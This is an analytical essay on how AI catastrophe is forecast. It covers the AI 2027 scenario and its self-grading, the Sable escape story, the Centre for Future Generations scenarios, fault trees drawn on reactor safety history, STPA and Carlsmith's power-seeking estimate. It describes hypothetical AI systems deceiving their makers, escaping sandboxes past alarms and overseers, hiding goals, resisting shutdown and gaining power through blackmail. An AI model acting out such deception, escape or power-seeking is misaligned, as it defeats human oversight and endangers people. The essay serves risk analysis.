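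The neurologist Steven Novella summarises the plot in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026). A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up AI research, and each generation helps to build the next. The company realises that it can no longer guarantee that its system shares the company's goals, but it continues because China and other companies are close behind. The American and Chinese systems eventually merge under a treaty, and for a while most people prosper. Then the merged system releases a biological agent that kills everyone. In an alternative ending, which has had much less attention, the company slows down and humans stay in charge.

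A "best guess" of this kind can be very improbable. In football, 1–1 is often the most likely exact score, but only about one match in nine ends that way. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. A vaguer account would have been more likely to come true, but he thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when any particular one is unlikely. He said the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, which means Kokotajlo then thought events were about as likely as not to take longer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen described themselves as highly uncertain when they announced the scenario, and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

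Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a different purpose, to illustrate and tie together the abstract arguments in the first part of the book. In the second part, an AI called Sable escapes from Galvanic, the fictional company that made it, and eventually destroys humanity. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they can't predict which breakthroughs will come, or in what order, any more than they can predict the exact weather a month from now. They are unsure whether anything like the story will happen soon, but they set it as early as possible because a story close to the present is easier to write and needs fewer invented technologies.

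Yudkowsky and Soares also slowed their story down. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable could then have become superintelligent almost at once. They considered this entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. They make a similar point about strange details. Most people in 1925 had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, so explaining social media and obesity to them would have meant first changing their whole picture of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be just as strange, and they describe their story as less realistic because it is more plausible.

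This is candid, but it makes the story weak evidence about how events will go. If writers choose events partly for how believable they sound, a reader who finds the story believable learns mostly that they chose well. Yudkowsky made a related criticism of other people's stories in *Burdensome Details*, an essay that discusses the Istanbul experiment, where he warned of futurists "spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

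The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote a set of scenarios so that policymakers would not have to rely on just one. It started with 25 factors that could shape the development of AI and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of each other. They include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether developers know how to make very capable systems share their goals, and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. It treated each factor as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. Its staff then discarded pairs and triplets of factors that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out an intense AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. They grouped the remaining combinations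 by similarity and revised the results with outside experts.

*The future of AI* contains the final set, five scenarios with two endings each. Each scenario opens with a list of its assumptions. In "Plateau", for example, AI companies run short of high-quality data, agents struggle with long tasks, and investors lose interest. The endings depend on the result of one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and people go on using cheap and fairly safe tools. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival publishes the weights of a similar model. A research group then removes that model's safeguards, which leads to a wave of automated hacking.

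The Centre says its scenarios are not predictive. If four of the ten endings were disasters, that would not mean the chance of disaster was 40%, because the Centre's staff did not choose scenarios only by how likely they were. They left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse, because they thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. They did not consider the omitted futures unlikely.

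### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

*AI 2027* contains so many dates and numbers that people can check it against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast the real world was moving compared with the scenario. Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That figure comes from the version published in February 2026, which they updated in July.

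That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories to stop these from dominating, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the lower figure because they think computing power is a weaker measure of progress than what AI systems can do with it.

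| | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software) by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

On coding, the result depends on which prediction one checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that they can complete. On this measure, real progress was at 0.66 of the pace shown in the graph the authors originally shared, which contained an error, and at 1.04 of the pace on a central path from their model at the time.

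They were least accurate on how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The AI Futures Project said its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it made the estimate before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year.

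Most of the qualitative predictions held up. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, but few people use them, while specialised coding agents start to change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both descriptions right, along with the prediction that agents would be impressive but unreliable. They gave themselves little credit for describing companies that write documents on how their models should behave, because companies were already doing this when the scenario came out. They noted one possible miss. The scenario had no incidents in late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They were unsure whether this counted because users had partly prompted it.

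Authors who grade their own predictions can be generous, especially when the predictions are vague. One reader pointed out that the authors had credited themselves with predicting that companies would update their models "frequently" without ever having said how often that was. Numerical predictions are harder to grade generously, and on those the authors reported that events were behind the scenario's schedule.

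Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the result to correct the scenario's dates. In the story, AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 32 to 51 months, which means late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

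This correction assumes that events will follow the same course, but more slowly. Their method also allows for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they did not say beforehand what would count as veering off. Without such a test, they could keep stretching the schedule for years without changing the later part of the story.

### What early success implies about the ending

In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress, which his co-author Alexander reviews in *Introducing AI 2027*. Most of it came true. AI systems beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, and the United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half early. An expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. Some of this success may be luck, since people pay more attention to forecasters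 who have already been right, but a detailed five-year forecast that is mostly right is evidence that people can say something useful about where AI is going.

Checking the 2025 part of *AI 2027* against actual events does little to test its account of a loss of control. That account depends on an AI system deceiving its makers successfully over a long period, and on a company continuing to use a system that it has reason to distrust. Both steps come later in the scenario.

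The early steps of *AI 2027* also fit other scenarios. In "Plateau", coding agents become popular in late 2025, while general-purpose agents are slow and expensive and often get sidetracked. A reader who checked both scenarios at the end of 2025 would have found much the same correct predictions in each, though *AI 2027* goes on to human extinction and "Plateau" to a slump in AI investment. Suppose she had given the *AI 2027* scenario a 10% chance, and thought the developments of 2025 were 80% likely if it was right and 60% likely if it was wrong. Her odds of 1 to 9 would be multiplied by 80/60, and her estimate would rise to about 13%. She would learn more from events that are likely in only one of the scenarios.

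Some of the incorrect predictions in *AI 2027* are more informative than the correct ones. In the scenario, AI research speeds up because AI systems do an increasing share of it, so an error about that speed-up affects almost everything that follows. How far ahead the leading developer is also matters. The Centre for Future Generations included this among its nine factors partly because a larger lead gives a developer more time to work on making its systems safe. A two-month lead leaves little time for that. The schedule may therefore be slower than in the scenario while the competitive pressure is worse.

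Even accurate forecasts of test scores may not settle when the dangerous systems will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by many years about when AI will match humans at most work, because one thinks the tests are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Claims that systems share their makers' goals are also hard to check. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned "until something goes properly wrong". He hoped research into how models work internally would eventually produce measurements as easy to check as a coding score.

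Critics of the scenario can record their own predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by one such critic, predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The second prediction separates his view from that of *AI 2027*, if both sides can agree on what "meaningfully" means. The first is harder to grade. People could already disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was particularly scary, since nobody died and engineers contained it.

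### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could be useful for stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible, and setting bounds on its probability. They warned against using scenarios as the main tool for estimating how likely something is.

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to a trial, where the defence can raise reasonable doubt with a plausible story of how someone other than the defendant might have killed the victim, without showing that the story is probable. Similarly, a single sound account of how humans could lose control would refute the claim that they can't. But an account can sound plausible without being sound. Eric Xing's objection about viruses applies here, because the writer of a story in which an AI "designs a pathogen" has to show that the AI could get past the physical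 obstacles. Novella thinks that *AI 2027* is unlikely as a whole but that its basic elements are individually plausible. A proof of possibility needs roughly that verdict, though a specialist in each element would be a better judge than a general reader.

A scenario can also set a lower bound on the chance of losing control. An analyst who gives one scenario a 2% chance must put the overall chance at 2% or higher. This would have helped the Istanbul forecasters who were asked only about the diplomatic break. But the bound is only as reliable as the 2% estimate, and people tend to set that estimate too high when the story is vivid.

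A detailed scenario also exposes assumptions. Someone who says only that AI will transform the world can avoid saying how much it speeds up research or how far ahead the leading company is. *AI 2027* had to give estimates for both, and within a year both had turned out to be too high. Readers could then argue about whether the revised estimate of the speed-up was right, since much of the later timetable depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask sceptics to write an equally detailed story of how things turn out. In their experience, optimistic stories rely on AI being unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A sceptic may fairly reply that they are judging what is realistic by the very arguments he rejects, but the exercise still helps both sides see which assumption to argue about.

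Scenarios also let people rehearse decisions. A policymaker can ask how a proposed law would work in each of the Centre's futures. Safety rules for a few large companies might work well if those companies keep control of the best models, but do little once someone has removed the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. The policymaker can learn this even if neither situation ever arises. A rehearsal can also reveal practical gaps, such as nobody knowing which official may order a data centre to shut down.

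Rehearsals don't show which future deserves the most preparation, so some planners add probabilities. Tetlock, despite what he saw in the Canadian exercise, later argued with J. Peter Scoblic for combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a project of the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the forecasting platform Metaculus, offers one procedure. Planners identify the factors that matter most to a policy and are most uncertain, and forecasters answer questions about them. Some of these questions are ones the forecasters might not have thought to ask without the scenarios. Planners then use the forecasts to see which scenarios are becoming more likely.

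### When one story crowds out the rest

The main objection to a famous scenario is that readers stop thinking about other possibilities. Tetlock's experts had trouble keeping alternatives in mind after imagining a few futures in detail, and most people who read *AI 2027* will not go on to read nine other endings. A policymaker who has read about a race between one American company and one Chinese company may prepare for that race and neglect a slow loss of control in which no company does anything dramatic. The story may also discredit the warning. If 2027 passes quietly, many people will conclude the danger was imaginary, even though the authors always thought events might take longer.

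Lifland replies that vagueness is also a problem, because people can't test or improve a forecast without specific claims. The first-year grading supports his point. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project have also published more than one story, including the alternative ending and a January 2026 piece by Steven Veld about several superhuman AIs competing for control.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept the objection. They say that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one, but that they had neither the time nor the space to write more. They tried to compensate by showing that Sable has many options at each stage and picks one arbitrarily, and they sketch other beginnings on their website. In one, AI progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In another, AI systems gradually spread through the economy without any breakthrough, and people patch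 problems as they appear, until one ordinary day the systems become able to cut humanity out if they tried. They also say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that readers should judge it on those.

That is a fair answer for their own book. But a hundred stories would not establish their claim that almost all paths lead to the same end and that the end is therefore an "easy call". Writers can produce a hundred stories with whichever outcome they expect, good or disastrous. The stories would show that many routes lead to each outcome, but not what share of all possible routes lead there.

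Using a set of scenarios makes it harder for one story to dominate, but the probabilities can still add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's experts considered several futures and gave them probabilities that totaled 158%. Support theory suggests describing the ways of keeping control in as much detail as the ways of losing it, then making the probabilities add up to 100%. Describing both in equal detail is difficult because of another bias that Tversky and Kahneman noted. People who think in scenarios overestimate the probability of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and underestimate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

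Detailed stories can mislead people in either direction, depending on whose plan the writer follows. In a takeover story, which follows the AI's plan, each step seems likely once the previous one has succeeded, and the reader may not notice how many small things could have stopped it, such as someone querying a bill, a server going down, or an engineer coming back early. The same bias makes a company's safety measures look more reliable than they are when the story follows the humans' plan.

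## Can engineers' methods list the paths to an AI accident?

Engineers who assess the safety of reactors and aircraft often start from the accident and work backwards, looking for everything that could cause it. If they could list every path to an AI accident, nobody would have to choose between stories that each follow one path, because the list would include the path an accident would actually take. The nuclear industry began trying to make such lists for reactors in the 1950s. Its record shows that engineers can write much of the list but can never be sure it is complete.

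### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident, called the top event, to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Gates show how the failures combine. An AND gate requires everything below it to happen (a conjunction), and an OR gate requires at least one thing below it to happen (a disjunction).

Suppose a company tests an AI agent in a sealed environment and wants to know how likely the agent is to reach the internet and stay there for an hour. A small tree, with invented probabilities for a single test, might look like this:

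- The agent reaches the internet and stays there for an hour (AND)
  - The agent gets out (OR)
    - Someone has set up the firewall wrongly: 2%
    - The agent finds an unknown flaw in the software: 3%
  - Nobody stops it (AND)
    - The automatic alarm fails: 10%
    - The engineer on duty overlooks the traffic: 20%

If the four failures are independent, the chance that the agent gets out is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. The chance that both safeguards fail is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.1%, or one test in 1,000.

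The tree contains two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. One is the badly set firewall, the failed alarm and the inattentive engineer, and the other has the software flaw in place of the firewall. Each describes a pathway without dates or names. The cut sets also help the company decide what to fix. Both include the alarm, so halving its failure rate would halve the total risk, while a perfectly set firewall would cut it by only about 40%.

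An event tree runs forwards from an initial failure and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Out of 1,000 escapes, for example, the alarm would catch 900, and the engineer would notice 80 of the remaining 100. If the company's internet provider then cut the connection in 15 of the last 20 cases, the agent would stay online in five. Analysts often combine the two methods, using fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail and event trees to work out what happens next.

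Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose the engineer looks at the traffic only when the alarm sounds. Whenever the alarm fails, she will miss the escape too, so the chance that both fail is 10% instead of 2%. The top event becomes five times as likely, at about one test in 200, even though each safeguard's own failure rate is unchanged. A shared cause has a similar effect, as when a technician makes the same mistake on two pumps and both break down.

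### What the Reactor Safety Study foresaw

In 1953 the head of statistics at Hanford, where General Electric made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, proposed examining each event in the chain leading to a disaster and combining the results into a probability. According to *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Bartel, 2016), the company found within eight months that it could not produce realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure.

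In a later attempt, in the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year, which nobody found believable. The lower figure means one accident in ten million billion years, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The government's nuclear experts blamed the error on the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause.

In 1972 they recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a much larger effort. More than 50 people worked on it for three years, and the NRC published the result, the Reactor Safety Study, in October 1975. It was the first large study to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. It put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor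 per year. It also found that small leaks of cooling water contributed more to the risk than people had thought, and the large pipe breaks that designers had focused on contributed less.

A panel chaired by the physicist Hal Lewis reviewed the study in 1978. Bartel reports that the panel praised the methods but found that the study understated its uncertainties and had not properly accounted for earthquakes, fires and human error. The study covered only two reactors, and only at full power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

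Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began when pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. The backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed the valve as closed. When the main cooling pumps began to shake, the operators switched them off, and the fuel overheated.

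Nobody had written down that exact sequence in advance, but the study had identified the right type of accident. It listed small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown (NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*, 2011). The warning did not prevent the accident, in part because listing a danger doesn't make anyone act on it. The study also drew attention to accidents in which a plant loses all its electrical power, but the NRC did not issue a rule on those until 1988.

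Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's panel, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences, even with 40 years of hindsight. That is strong evidence that careful people can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. He called the probabilities "more or less right" but said they were wrong in places where the analysts lacked data or experiments. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the United States, which had roughly 70 reactors at the time, should have expected a core melt about once every 290 years. It had a partial one within four years. One accident can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but it gave people reason to doubt it.

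### The branch nobody drew

Reactor analysts in 1975 may have found all the important accident sequences, but they could not prove it. The completeness problem is that nobody can show that a list of accident pathways leaves none out, since a fault tree can include only failures that analysts thought of.

In the example above, suppose the company has forgotten about a contractor's laptop that is connected to both the test environment and the internet, and the laptop gives the agent a 5% chance of getting out. The true chance of an escape is then about 9.7% instead of 4.9%, and the risk of the top event is nearly one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. The original tree's four probabilities could all be accurate and its arithmetic correct, so an inspector who checked only what was in the tree would find no mistake.

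Analysts also leave things out deliberately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear safety, complains that risk studies assume reactor pressure vessels cannot fail, even though brittle metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. It says they also assume that ageing causes no damage and that workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. Critics who know about exclusions like these can challenge them, unlike omissions that nobody has noticed.

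Physics makes the problem smaller for reactors. Fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the cooling system removes, so every path to a meltdown must involve too much heat or too little cooling. The first division of the tree is therefore complete, even if the branches below it are not. An analyst of AI could also start with a complete division, between AI systems taking control and people giving it up, but it would help her much less in deciding which failures to look for.

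People who read a fault tree are bad at noticing what is missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed volunteers a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The group that saw it attributed about 8% of failures to the seventh branch. Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so the second group should have attributed about 47% of failures to that branch, but it attributed only 14%.

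Experienced mechanics did better, but they also fell well short of correcting for the missing branches. Tversky and Koehler, whose theory of how descriptions affect judgement draws on this experiment, report that mechanics assigned a 22% probability to causes outside the battery, fuel system and engine when the tree left those causes unnamed, and 44% when it listed them. The mechanics must already have known about some of the unnamed causes, such as ignition faults. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully for missing branches.

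Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the reasons psychologists have proposed for this: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people put them under one of the remaining branches, and that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The third would be especially worrying when a company shows officials a diagram of how its own AI system could go wrong.

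Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two, an early example of what Tversky and Koehler later called unpacking.

### Drawing the paths to an AI catastrophe

The simplest diagrams of AI risk are flowcharts of scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) charts six dangers, including sudden and gradual loss of control. In the sudden case, a developer builds and deploys a superintelligent AI, which makes biological weapons and drones and uses them to kill everyone. Chin took this pathway from a work of fiction and accepts that some readers will find it unrealistic. He notes that arguments for sudden loss of control usually leave out the physical steps and present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence.

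In the gradual case, companies adopt AI widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. The diagrams help show where safeguards could go. For the sudden pathway, Chin puts most safeguards early, such as halting development before AI systems can automate too much AI research. For the gradual one, he puts them late, because people want capable AI and the harm comes from how society absorbs it. But the flowcharts show only one scenario per danger, and Chin says that other plausible scenarios are missing. They also give no probabilities, so they don't show how likely each scenario is.

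In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break a catastrophe into stages linked by arrows: a dangerous process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and attempts to preserve or recover what is left fail too. "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument," they write. Evidence that an AI agent can break into a computer network supports an early arrow but doesn't show whether people could restore the network afterwards. An argument that humanity would go extinct also has to explain why nobody would survive, given that people live in many different places and conditions.

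This is close to the chain of physical evidence that Eric Xing demanded. It is a fair demand of anyone who claims that a particular pathway would work. But missing evidence only leaves a step unproven. It doesn't show that the step would fail, since the system involved may not exist yet. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that people learn little about the overall risk from blocking one pathway until they have examined the alternatives. They give no probability of extinction, and they reject any single formula that multiplies factors such as capability and autonomy, because different pathways depend on different things.

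Anna Katariina Wisakanto and co-authors have tried to search for pathways more systematically by adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An assessor starts with a list of an AI system's features, grouped into its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. For each feature, she considers what harm it could do if it worked well or badly, and how it might interact with the others. She then traces pathways forwards from the features to possible harms, and backwards from the harms to the features that would make them possible. She ends up with risk levels in broad bands and a record of the assumptions behind each one.

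A catalogue like this leads an assessor to consider possibilities that a storyteller might skip, such as an AI that causes harm through incompetence at a chemical plant. But it can't help with a feature it doesn't list. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", though Wisakanto is one of their co-authors and they cite no test of it against an accident record.

### Putting a number on the top event

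A model posted online in June 2026 goes further and calculates a probability. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left, the top event in the middle and an event tree on the right. The top event is that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, and its calculated probability is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The left side lists six threats. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failing. For an AI that hides its real goals from its trainers, the central estimates are a 20% starting probability and barriers that fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, so its contribution is

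0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Adding the six contributions gives about 12.4%. The published figure is slightly higher because it comes from a simulation that varies the inputs.

That total includes only the threats on the list. The average threat contributes about two percentage points, so one overlooked threat of average size would raise the total to nearly 15%, above the top of the interval. The interval accounts for some uncertainty about the numbers in the tree, but not for the possibility that the tree is incomplete.

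The model also assumes that the barriers fail independently. This is hard to accept, since the same techniques for aligning AI appear as a barrier against three of the six threats, and an AI capable of deceiving one group of overseers may well deceive another. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the same central estimates would give a total of about 38%. The model's total could also be too high, because it adds the threats' probabilities as though no two threats could occur together. An AI that hides its goals might also resist being shut down, and the sum would count that case twice, so the total isn't reliable even as a lower bound.

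The interval is narrow mostly because the simulation varies each input separately, so high values for some tend to cancel out low values for others. When the modellers moved all six starting probabilities up or down together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. Many of the inputs are also guesses. For several barriers, the modellers acknowledge in their notes that no source gives the figure and that they inferred it.

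Still, the model's assumptions are clear enough for a reader to do these calculations, which she couldn't do if told only that the risk is 10%. She can replace a number she disagrees with or add a threat of her own. But the model's estimate isn't precise enough to justify a decimal place.

### Looking for lost control

Fault trees work best for accidents in which something breaks. An AI system may cause an accident while doing exactly what it was trained to do, which leaves no broken part to put at the bottom of the tree. Engineers can instead use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for ways in which control could be inadequate. Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to AI.

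The analyst first lists the losses she wants to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. She then diagrams who or what controls each process, how commands reach it, and how the controller learns what the process is doing. For each command, she asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it would do harm, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. For example, an overseer might never tell an AI agent to halt, or might halt it halfway through moving a hospital's records. The overseer might also send the command an hour after the damage is done, or let the agent resume before anyone has fixed the fault.

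The analyst then looks for reasons why a sensible person might do any of these things. Often the controller has a false belief about the process. At Three Mile Island, the panel wrongly indicated that the valve was shut. Similarly, an overseer might leave an agent running because her screen shows that it has stopped. An analyst using STPA examines the screen and the overseer's beliefs, while a fault tree may record only "operator error".

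Asking about commands in a fixed order makes omissions less likely, because the questions are the same whatever the cause of the problem. But the analysis depends on the diagram. If an agent finds a password and opens a connection that nobody drew, the analyst will not have asked about it. The method is therefore better at revealing missing safeguards on known channels than at revealing unknown channels.

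Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple arrangement with a single controller during normal operation, and illustrate it with an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They acknowledge that they have not yet fully covered groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or situations with no single controller. These are close to the cases that Amodei and Hubinger warned about in September 2026. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method would work for an AI as capable as a person, and there can be no evidence on it yet.

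"Loss of control" also has a broader meaning in STPA than Bengio and colleagues give it. It covers any case where a system leaves its safe limits, even if an engineer brings it back a minute later. Most of the failures the method finds would therefore be ordinary accidents, although a lasting loss of control could begin as one of them.

### Why AI is harder than a reactor

Jackson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They studied catastrophic misuse of AI and some forms of loss of control, and concluded that methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries are of limited use for the most advanced AI systems. Those methods depend on engineers being able to identify the ways a system might fail and set limits on what it will do. That is easier for a nuclear reactor, whose parts have known functions and which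 stays in one place, than for a general-purpose AI, which can attempt almost anything its users ask for or it plans itself, in settings its developer has never seen, and whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

People also respond to what an AI system does. Most of the risk models that Jackson and colleagues reviewed represent an attack as a fixed series of steps against a defender who never changes. Real defenders change their methods, and attackers then change theirs, sometimes within a single attack. A stuck valve doesn't adapt in this way when operators close it off. An analyst could add these responses to the model, but each one requires more numbers, for which she may have no data.

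Failures can also depend on one another, which adds to the work of modelling them. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Some workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the data are so poor, because the extra detail can make a guess look precise.

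One way round the lack of data is to use data from similar systems. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse that replaces its picking machines with AI-driven robots. An analyst can start with the failure record of the old machines, add a small chance of an extreme failure that only the AI would cause, and correct both as the new robots build up a record. This is sensible for a warehouse, but there is no comparable failure record for a loss of control to a system more capable than people, and the small chance of an extreme failure is what the analyst needs to estimate.

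The workshop's experts suggested that many present methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Cybersecurity analysts have MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use. Loss of control has no equivalent, and nobody has objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is large enough. A lower bound can help compare safeguards, but a company can't use it to show that its system is safe, because that requires knowing how high the risk could be.

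Testing the models is harder still. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but AI modellers have no past catastrophes to check against, and their work is meant to prevent any. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as changing an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total risk but the same safeguard comes first in all of them, a decision-maker has some reason to choose it. This agreement between models is weaker evidence if the modellers have read the same papers and overlooked the same danger.

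### What the European Union asks for

Despite these difficulties, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for risk modelling. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 3.3, signatories that develop the most advanced models undertake to carry out "systemic risk modelling". According to Chin, the Code defines this as an organised effort to set out the pathways by which a model could cause large-scale harm. The risks it names include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

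Under the Code, companies are therefore asked for pathways, in the plural, by which the harm might happen. A company could provide these with a fault tree, an STPA diagram or a flowchart like Chin's, without predicting which path events will take. This is a more reasonable request than the one reporters put to Jacob Coxon.

The Code also requires the methods to be "state of the art", but according to Jackson and colleagues it doesn't define the term, and researchers don't agree on a definition. If one company submitted a single flowchart and another a catalogue of hundreds of hazards, a regulator would have no settled standard for comparing them. There is also no agreed test of whether a list of pathways covers enough.

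A regulator could make some progress without choosing a method. It could ask each company to publish the pathways it considered, the ones it left out and why, and its evidence for each step, with dangerous technical details removed. Outsiders could then look for missing pathways. The 1978 experiment suggests that they should write their own list before reading the company's.

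## How do forecasters put a probability on a danger whose path they cannot trace?

Nobody can show that a list of pathways is complete, so forecasters cannot get the total risk by adding up the probabilities of the pathways on it. They can instead name a few broad conditions that almost every pathway would have to meet, estimate the probability of each, and multiply those probabilities together. Or they can ask well-informed people for a single overall figure.

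### Six conditions for a catastrophe

The best-known estimate of the first kind comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. (An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.) He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.

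| By 2070 | Probability if the rows above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek unintended power than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
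| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row describes a loss of control, so Carlsmith put the chance of losing control in this way at a little over 5%.

He divided a general danger into premises that don't include any particular company, weapon or sequence of events. Elsewhere in the report he lists ways an AI system could gain power, including paying or blackmailing people and developing new technology, but his estimate doesn't depend on which of them the system uses.

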